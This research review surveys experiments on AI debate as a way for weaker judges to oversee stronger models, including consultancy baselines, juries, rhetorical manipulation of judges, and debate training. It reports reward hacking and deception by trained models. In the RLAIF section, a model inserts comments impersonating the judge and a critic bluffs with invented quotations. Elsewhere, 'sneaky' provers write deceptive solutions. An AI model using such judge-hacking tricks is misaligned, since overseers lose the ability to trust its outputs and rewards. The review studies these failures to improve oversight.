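Debate's advantage over consultancy was significant for human judges, both when they only read a transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models (p = 0.048). Being able to ask questions did not make them more accurate in debates. Their confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. In transcript-only debates, they gave 65 per cent of their verdicts with at least 75 per cent confidence, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right.

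The model judge's 22-point gain overstates the benefit of debate. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. A judge that believes the consultant this often will score close to 50 per cent in assigned consultancy, however good the consultant is. The ten-point gain for human judges is a better guide, and it matches the gain Michael and colleagues found with human debaters.

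Khan and colleagues then examined what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They made 20 debaters of varying skill from four models, ran a tournament, and rated each debater on the Elo scale used in chess. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was more accurate with the higher-rated debaters.

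In consultancy, the judge's accuracy fell instead, because choosing the most persuasive of many arguments helped consultants who defended wrong answers more than it helped honest ones. This contrast with debate is some of the best evidence for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when both sides can quote from a story the judge cannot see. However, a model trained to deceive might find much better lies. Developers had already trained these models to be honest, and the researchers only chose among arguments the models happened to write.

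### Tasks without a hidden text

Because a future AI system may have the same documents as its supervisor and understand them better, Kenton and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. On tasks where the debaters had no hidden text, debate did not reliably beat the judge's own direct answer. They said strong evidence for debate would be a significant gain over a judge who answered without the article, and even matching a judge who could read it, but they found neither.

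Debate did show one advantage when the stronger model defended the answer it would have chosen anyway. Judges accepted that answer less often when an opponent argued against it than when the model argued alone. In training, this would make the judge less likely to reward a confident mistake. But a judge who agrees less often may also reject some correct answers, so the benefit depends on which answers it rejects.

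Researchers have also tested other kinds of advantage. In a 2025 benchmark by Sudhir and colleagues, mentioned in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the difference was access to tools. A scaling study by Engels and colleagues (2025) varied the general strength of the system and its overseer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the study covered four games: debate, Mafia (in which players try to identify hidden enemies), detecting backdoors in code, and a war game. For a given Elo gap, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in every game as the other system became stronger.

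### When the critic is a better judge than the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps. The judge saw the full problem and a proposed solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples and fill in a grid exactly as the rule requires.

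In this version of debate, one copy of the stronger model proposes a solution and another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees. The two then argue before the weaker model. Debate was compared with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. Neither method required a model to defend a claim it judged false, so forced lying did not put consultancy at a disadvantage.

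The researchers used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. Plain accuracy would have overrated a lenient judge. If three-quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 75 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 is about 43 out of 100.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy in points (95% interval) | Judge did its own check, consultancy | Judge did its own check, debate |
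|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself, based on a review of the judges' written reasoning.

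Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was either no better or less than a point better, so it had nothing useful to add. The judges in those pairs also checked less when they had a critic, and tended to summarise its opinion as if it were a witness's testimony.

The results depended on how the critic's ability to check solutions compared with the judge's. A more familiar measure, whether a model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, did not predict the results. All the stronger models were better at checking, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing.

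Where debate worked, it helped mostly by leading the judge to reject bad solutions. The judge's approval rate for incorrect solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while its rejection rate for correct ones hardly changed. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat the mistake. Extra computation alone did not explain the gain on the programming problems. Adding a second consultant, who produced and defended its own solution, had no clear effect with the larger judge and made the smaller one worse.

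Elasky and colleagues also repeated the first programming test with a stronger judge and with simpler instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy score | Debate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 |
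| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 |

The debate score barely moved, but debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about 2 because the consultancy score rose. Roughly half of the original gain disappeared with a change of wording. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair.

In the successful pairs, the judge scored within three points of the critic. The judge had learned to reject solutions it would have accepted alone, but it had not become clearly better than the critic. A developer who already trusted the critic could have used its verdict and skipped the debate. These critics were free to give their honest opinion, so the experiment shows how well a judge can use good criticism but gives little evidence about how well it would resist a deliberately misleading critic.

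Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. The successful pairs were the most capable and included both puzzle pairs, so the critic's advantage is hard to separate from general ability and the type of task. Elasky and colleagues present their condition as a hypothesis that developers can test before using debate, by measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

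### Exhibits and reasoning

Much of the difference between these results depends on whether a debater can show the judge evidence that settles the point. When the judge cannot see the story but quotations from it are verified, each side can produce evidence and neither can forge it, as in the economists' models of disclosure in court. A single quotation may then end the dispute. Khan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing parts of the debate. A model judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it saw quotations and arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments, where a liar could invent a different story.

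Part of the gain in these tests therefore comes from finding evidence that the judge lacked. This would also explain why arguments did not help in Parrish's studies, where judges already had the quotations and some time to read the story.

A debater can't demonstrate better reasoning by quoting a passage. Suppose two advisers show a baker pages 6 and 61 of her lease and agree on the wording but disagree about how a court would read the repair clause. Another quotation won't help her choose between them. She has to follow their reasoning, and the adviser who understands the law better may not be the one she finds more convincing.

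Some reasoning, however, can be turned into an exhibit that the judge can check. In the programming test, a critic could name an input on which the proposed program would fail, and on the puzzles it could point to an example that did not fit the proposed rule. The judge might never have found either, but could check it once the critic had pointed it out. This fits Elasky's finding that the gains occurred where judges checked for themselves, and it suggests that hidden text is only one way to give debaters something to show.

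Debate length is a weaker explanation, although Parrish's short exchanges failed and Michael's longer debates succeeded. In a third of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after a change of mind, before the other side could reply. But Khan's model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker ones got worse as the debate continued. In Elasky's study, removing every speech after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference in the successful pairs, and 94 to 99 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same. In the PSPACE theorem, longer debates let a judge settle harder questions, but none of these experiments has shown that benefit.

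Some of debate's advantage may also come from the judge hearing both sides, even if they don't respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate between trained models with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer. On hard questions the judge was right 56.7 per cent of the time with one consultant, 62.0 per cent with two and 65.7 per cent with debate. On easy questions the figures were 73.5, 82.2 and 82.5 per cent. Refutation helped on the hard questions, but the second case accounted for more than half of the gain there and nearly all of it on the easy ones.

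Debater skill matters. Debates between GPT-4 debaters brought no gain in Michael's study, but they did in Khan's, which used a newer version with better instructions and 16 attempts at each argument. Both studies often attributed honest debaters' losses to evidence they had overlooked or chosen badly. More skilled debaters would make fewer such mistakes, but they would also be harder to catch when they lied.

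A stronger judge makes better use of a debate, as Khan and colleagues found with every set of debaters they tried, but also needs it less, as the rerun with the larger Qwen judge showed. Whether the judge is human may also matter. Carro and colleagues found that people became more accurate after debates without any hidden text, while weaker language models mostly did not. Their participants already had beliefs about the subject, whereas Michael's judges had no strong opinion at first about a story they had never read. A judge who starts out convinced of the wrong answer may be much harder to help.

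## Judges' prior beliefs and the use of juries, 2018–2026

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true, because judges already hold beliefs about most questions that matter. Many people accept the invalid argument "all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they know that roses are flowers. A judge who did this would reward whichever debater agreed with her, and the debaters would learn in training to repeat her opinions.

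One suggested remedy is to use several judges, like a jury. Carro and colleagues credit the suggestion to Irving and the UK's AI Security Institute, in work from 2025.

### When a majority is wiser than its members

The mathematical argument for juries dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet analyzed majority votes among judges who make their mistakes independently. He showed that the majority is more reliable than any one judge if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time.

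| Each judge is right | A majority of 5 is right | A majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 68% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 32% | 2% |

Real judges do better on some questions than on others. Suppose each judge is right 80 per cent of the time on half the questions, but only 40 per cent on the other half, where a common misconception misleads most people. Each judge is right 60 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 63 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 only 51 per cent, because the larger jury is almost always wrong on the half with the misconception.

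A dishonest debater could make this worse by steering the debate towards such questions. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries with varied members may reduce this risk.

A jury is harder to fool when its members have different misconceptions. Suppose a liar can end the debate on any of 50 small claims, and a judge has a fixed misconception about 4 per cent of such claims. The chance that at least one of the 50 will fool her is 87 per cent. With five judges whose misconceptions are unrelated, the chance that some claim fools a majority is only about 3 per cent. If all five have the same misconceptions, the chance is still 87 per cent.

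In a companion paper, *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision and argue that cognitive and social scientists should study it.

### People who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected judges from 650 candidates, choosing 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who doubted it. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease after a debate or a consultancy.

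Debate helped judges with mainstream views most. Sceptical judges changed their answers in similar ways under debate and consultancy, so hearing an opponent helped them least, although they most needed correcting. Debate did reduce their overconfidence. Among mainstream judges who were wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0 per cent under consultancy and 9.9 per cent under debate.

For their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror molecules, rather than familiar controversies. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each development, with one true and one false statement in each pair. About half of the 507 participants began with the right general belief about their topic and half with the wrong one. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft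 will probably also believe the false statement that American work on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s stopped at exploratory research. The true statement was that the United States had banned such flights.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Their only advantage over the participants was better knowledge of the subject, since they had no hidden text to quote from. Participants chose an answer both before and after the debate.

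| What the participants saw | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, in the group that later talked with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, in the group that later talked with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The headline gain of 16.3 points is statistically significant, but it is the largest of three similar measurements, one per group, which average about ten points. The group with the largest gain also started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may only reflect an unlucky start.

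The lack of a gain from consultancy is unsurprising, because the researchers assigned consultants the false statement half the time.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related claims. For example, a debate about American policy on supersonic flight might be followed by a question about whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after it, with a p-value of 1.0 after correction for multiple tests. They suggest that the benefit transfers, because final accuracy was almost the same as when the question matched the debate. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is consistent with both full transfer and none.

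### Debaters who know what the judge thinks

The debaters in that study did not know what the judge believed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested debaters that did, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. The researchers established which side of a subjective question a model favoured, described to it a judge who held the opposite view, and let it choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the judge's side.

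This is a problem for the 2018 version of debate, in which both agents choose their own answers. If both choose whatever the judge already believes, nobody presents the other case. Assigning the sides guarantees an opponent, but it forces one model to argue against its own view. Models were less persuasive when they did this, which should help the judge reach the right answer whenever a model's own view is correct. Yet in pairwise comparisons, arguments against the model's own view received higher quality ratings. A judge who scores debaters on argument quality may therefore reward a different side from the one that persuades her.

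### Models told what to believe

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the October 2026 debates, collecting more than 75,000 decisions. Some models judged without an assigned belief, while others were told to hold a particular general belief, which was correct in half of the cases.

| Judge | No assigned belief, before and after debate | Assigned belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
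| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% (significant) | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% (significant) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% (significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The small open model Gemma-3-4B did far worse. Without an assigned belief, its accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent after it read both cases, which is no better than chance.

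The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could do little to improve their answers. Assigning beliefs to the models left more room for improvement, but assigned beliefs are a poor imitation of human error. Each model had instructions both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the arguments.

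### Whether judges can withstand a skilled advocate

None of these debaters had practised exploiting human weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) took four detective stories with known culprits and had language models argue that either the culprit or an innocent suspect was guilty. In most versions, one debater used logical fallacies, professional jargon, extra length, or anchoring, which exploits people's attachment to the first information they receive. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

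The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The sample was too small to show an effect for any single trick. The 88 people who could later say which side had used a trick chose that side less often (48 per cent, compared with 63 per cent of the others), which suggests that recognising a trick may weaken its effect.

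The opponent had no chance to point out the tricks, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches. The opponent's speeches still replied to the original versions. The longer speeches also contained an additional reason, which judges might have been right to count in their favour. The result shows that rhetoric sways judges when nobody exposes it, but not how much a live opponent would help.

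Speaking order may matter too. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so the difference may come from some stories being easier to solve than others.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how strong current AI systems are as advocates. In conversations about British policy, AI systems shifted people's attitudes 4.6 points further than the 56 elite competitive debaters did, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

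The AI's advantage seemed to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had made things up.

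These conversations had one persuader and no correct answer, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They suggest that a judge cannot detect falsehoods without help and will depend heavily on the opposing debater. Giving both debaters the same word limit removes the advantage of saying more, but a false claim may take ten words to make and fifty to refute. The 2018 rule that one refuted point loses the debate would help if judges followed it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider exploitation of the judge the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters, for instance with word limits.

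The AI's influence mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This fading would help little in training, where the developer records the verdict immediately and the model learns from it.

### What a jury adds to a debate

Carro and colleagues tested voting by combining answers that people had already given in the October 2026 experiments. The accuracy of a plain majority rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028).

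Most of that improvement came from the debate, not the vote. In the same pool of participants, individuals were right 61.3 per cent of the time after the debate, so a plain vote added about one point and a weighted vote about four. Condorcet's theorem would give 66.7 per cent for three independent judges of that accuracy. Votes taken before the debate were no better than guessing, as the theorem implies for people who are right about half the time, so a jury can add to the benefit of a debate but cannot replace it.

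Weighting helped because confidence was informative. People who were at least 75 per cent confident after the debate were right 74.0 per cent of the time. However, training a debater to win over a weighted jury would reward it for making its supporters feel certain, and advisers in consultancy have already raised confidence without raising accuracy.

Unlike independent voters, courtroom jurors talk before they decide. When groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. When people talked with two language models instead, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant. These results give no sign that deliberation improves on a vote, though the discussions were much shorter than a real jury's.

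Panels of language models did not significantly improve group accuracy, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The design made success difficult because the researchers assigned beliefs so that half of the panels had a correct majority and half a mistaken one, always by a single member. If every model had kept its belief, a majority vote would have been right exactly half the time. Forcing panels of identical models to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

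In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered members gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. The mixed panels' accuracy was 61.3 per cent before the debate, fell to 58.3 per cent by the start of discussion, and rose to 64.3 per cent after it, a net gain of only three points. The researchers did not test whether a vote among varied models would do better.

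Different models can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries from five small language models. The best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the best single model's 89.55 per cent, because the strongest models made most of the same errors.

Voudouris and colleagues proposed varied juries as protection against a liar who searches for a claim that most judges get wrong. The debaters in the October 2026 study could not search for such a claim, because each had to defend a statement the researchers had written. The study therefore shows how juries handle ordinary disputes. Nobody has yet tested a varied jury against a debater trained to find its members' shared mistakes.

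## Training models by debate, 2022–2026

Most of the debaters in these experiments were ordinary language models instructed to argue, but the 2018 claim was about models trained over thousands of debates to win. OpenAI hoped that "properly trained" debaters would behave well on questions far beyond the judge's ability. Without this training, a model's lies are just the ones it happens to generate. During training, a model generates many different arguments, and those that win are reinforced, whether or not they are honest.

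Success in training means that the model's own answers become more accurate, and even an unreliable judge can help with that. Suppose a judge accepts 40 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The model is still rewarded four times as often for correct answers as for wrong ones. Another judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, but also accepts any answer that ends with "checked and verified". She would do better than the first judge in a test with untrained debaters, who seldom write those words. In training, however, a model that once wins with them may learn to write them every time. Researchers call this judge hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

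### Learning to criticise and to win

An early step was to teach models to find faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to summarise texts and criticise the summaries by imitating people's examples. One critique was that a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom when the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws, and 50 per cent more of the flaws that writers had planted in deliberately misleading summaries.

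Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. This is encouraging for debate, where the same model plays both sides. However, they found no clear sign that the models' critiques were catching up with their ability to tell whether a summary was flawed. An opponent with this weakness might recognise that an answer was flawed but fail to point out the flaw.

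These critics learned by imitation, without being rewarded for winning. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training models with that reward. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a QuALITY story that the judge could not see. Neither copy read the other's argument. Reinforcement learning rewarded the argument that the judge preferred and penalised the other.

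The debaters became more persuasive, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. When Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on questions with known answers, its accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67 per cent, so the first judge had learned to make better use of the arguments.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained only the debaters, which were copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, arguing about QuALITY stories. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the model before this training, although the training never used the correct answers.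 Training consultants in a similar way also made them more persuasive, but did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story, while consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. A second, untrained judge gave the debaters win rates that closely matched the first judge's (a correlation of 0.98), but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), probably because the consultants had learned what worked on the first judge.

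Refutation seemed to contribute little, since the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply. Arnesen and colleagues suggested that an opponent helps during training because an unsupported claim is less convincing next to a well-supported one.

### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, borrowed directly from interactive proofs. They wanted a model to write solutions that a weaker reader could check, much as courts publish written opinions to explain their decisions. They adapted the two conditions that define an interactive proof:

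- **Completeness:** the helpful prover writes correct solutions, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind of model.

This soundness condition is weaker than the original, which covers every possible prover. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues could test only some of the ways such a model might cheat.

Training alternated between a small verifier and a larger model, using school mathematics problems with known answers. The verifier first learned to predict which solutions were correct. The larger model then learned two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did. The next verifier learned from the solutions of earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones.

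The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. The helpful solutions became clearer, and people working under time pressure judged them more accurately. But training also made the sneaky solutions more deceptive, and people, unlike the verifier, became worse at judging them.

A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one trained to write checkable solutions, but people found its solutions difficult to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by training for checkability a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports avoiding this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check.

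As in consultancy, the verifier reads one solution at a time and nobody points out its errors. The verifier's training also requires known answers.

### Debate with a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward instead of a person. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The tasks resembled problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The team used the known answers only to measure the results, not in training.

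1. Alice reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. Bob, who is the same model in another role, reads it and writes a critique within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge reads both and decides, eight separate times, whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If she wins six of the eight, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

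The team compared this with training in which the judge saw only Alice's solution and with training that rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer.

| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy levelled off |
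| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Compared with the judge alone, rewarding correct answers brought 4.7 points more and debate brought 2.1 points more, about 45 per cent as much. That percentage is imprecise because the result for rewarding correct answers comes from a single run. The team put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but called this overconfident because they had treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

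After the peak, Alice learned, when training without Bob, to insert comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts on whether she was right became steadily less reliable. With Bob in the game, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's late solutions did not contain the same tricks.

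A developer with an answer key could stop the first kind of training when accuracy peaks and score only about two points lower than with debate. Without a key, the developer sees only the reward, which keeps rising while accuracy falls. Debate is therefore most useful when there is no answer key to show when training should stop.

#### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early trials without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. He also had the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before he wrote. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, since her reward no longer depends on being right if Bob wins whatever she writes. The word limit restored the balance, but it may have prevented Bob from explaining subtle errors.

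Even with the limit, Bob was not an honest critic. He often pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. His instructions usually told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely did, because he earned nothing when Alice won.

Members of the team accept this in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues his side regardless of guilt, and say that he may lie because the developer will keep only Alice's first answer. A prosecutor would be a closer comparison, since Bob always attacks, though neither kind of lawyer may knowingly lie to a court.

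A rebuttal from Alice helped with a weakened judge but not with the normal one. To weaken the judge, the team stopped it from reasoning privately and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then won by bluffing, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could write a rebuttal, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and her accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge.

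### How much the critic's training adds

Two other experiments from 2026 complicate this result. According to the DeepMind paper, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious criticisms. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing any model. They generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then calculated what would happen if each side chose its most successful contributions.

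| | DeepMind team | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | An easier set of mathematics problems | 28 programming, formal-proof and visual-puzzle questions |
| Main debater | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Ability at the start | Slightly below the judge's 66.7% | Near the top of what the problems could measure | At most 60% on each question |
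| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among samples |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose | Usually rose with a critic |
| Effect of the critic on the judge | Verdicts stayed reliable for longer | Judge hacking grew worse | Less judge hacking on programming and proofs |

The DeepMind team thinks Wells and colleagues limited their model's reasoning to 768 tokens because the model had already nearly mastered the problems. A strong starting model may also help explain the spurious criticisms. If most solutions are correct, a critic rewarded for rejections has few real errors to find. The proposer can still improve under such a critic, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Carro and colleagues consider judge exploitation an open challenge for debate training.

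Arcadia Alignment found that when the proposer selected solutions only for the judge's approval, its accuracy on programming fell as its win rate rose. Adding an ordinary critic, with no selection among its critiques, reversed this, but choosing the best of ten critiques made no significant further difference. A follow-up comment on Arcadia's post reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped considerably, while picking the harshest critique mostly did not. Some of the benefit attributed to an adversary may therefore come from asking the judge several times.

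The DeepMind team reached the opposite conclusion about the critic's training, because in its preliminary trials critics that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than no critic. The difference in method may explain this. Arcadia Alignment's selection can only pick from answers that a model already gives to one question, whereas DeepMind's reinforcement learning can teach a model a trick that works on every question. A fixed critic may handle selection but not reinforcement learning. Arcadia Alignment called its result inconclusive, since it had few questions and its estimates grew noisier as selection became stricter.

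One of its examples shows that a judge can reach the right verdict after hearing a flawed argument. A program was supposed to calculate how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a network. The critic tested it on three points in a row, with the walker starting in the middle. The program's formula gives 6, and the critic claimed the correct answer was 4. The judge then gave the program almost no chance of being right, compared with 59 per cent after a weaker critique. The program was wrong, but the critic's answer was wrong too. The correct answer is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach an end, one to return and three more on average to reach the other end.

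### Lying, refuting and false refutation

The DeepMind results support the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, at least for the debater who speaks first. Alice soon learned to deceive the judge when nobody could answer her, but not when Bob could. The team also instructed her to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction. Her accuracy reached about the same peak as before, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This was a mild test, since training might not override a model's own settled aim so easily.

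However, a refutation can also be a lie, which the 2018 claim does not cover. Without the word limit, Bob's false objections defeated correct solutions. Irving and colleagues relied on further replies to expose bad objections. Alice's rebuttals to Bob's bluffs are some evidence that this works, although she also used capital letters and accusations to persuade the judge.

In a separate test, the team used the correct answers to train Bob to recognise whether Alice was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. But when the team rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

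Tricks also have an advantage over honest arguments because they can be reused. Pretending to be the judge can work on any problem, but an honest critic has to find the particular error in each solution. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, learning from correct answers carried over to new problems much less well, while learning to please the judge was less affected.

These experiments also had a more modest aim than the 2018 proposal, which was intended to make both debaters honest. Here only Alice's first answer had to be right, so a developer who wanted to keep Bob as a trustworthy reviewer would need a different game.

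### Questions without an answer key

In mathematics, researchers could see when the judge went wrong, but the judge also had something definite to check. The DeepMind team expects persuasive falsehoods to be harder to recognise in subjective tasks. If Bob says the baker's lease is unreasonable, the judge may have no single line to check.

Mathematics may have made debate look worse in one respect, because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, which can be right even if her reasoning is flawed. Even after Bob exposed a bad step, the judge might have had to solve the problem to reach a verdict. Under the 2018 rules, by contrast, refuting one step could settle the debate.

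The team next wants to try tasks without definite answers, and suggests using a more powerful model in place of the answer key when training smaller ones. This could show whether debate brings the smaller models' answers closer to the larger model's, which may themselves be wrong.
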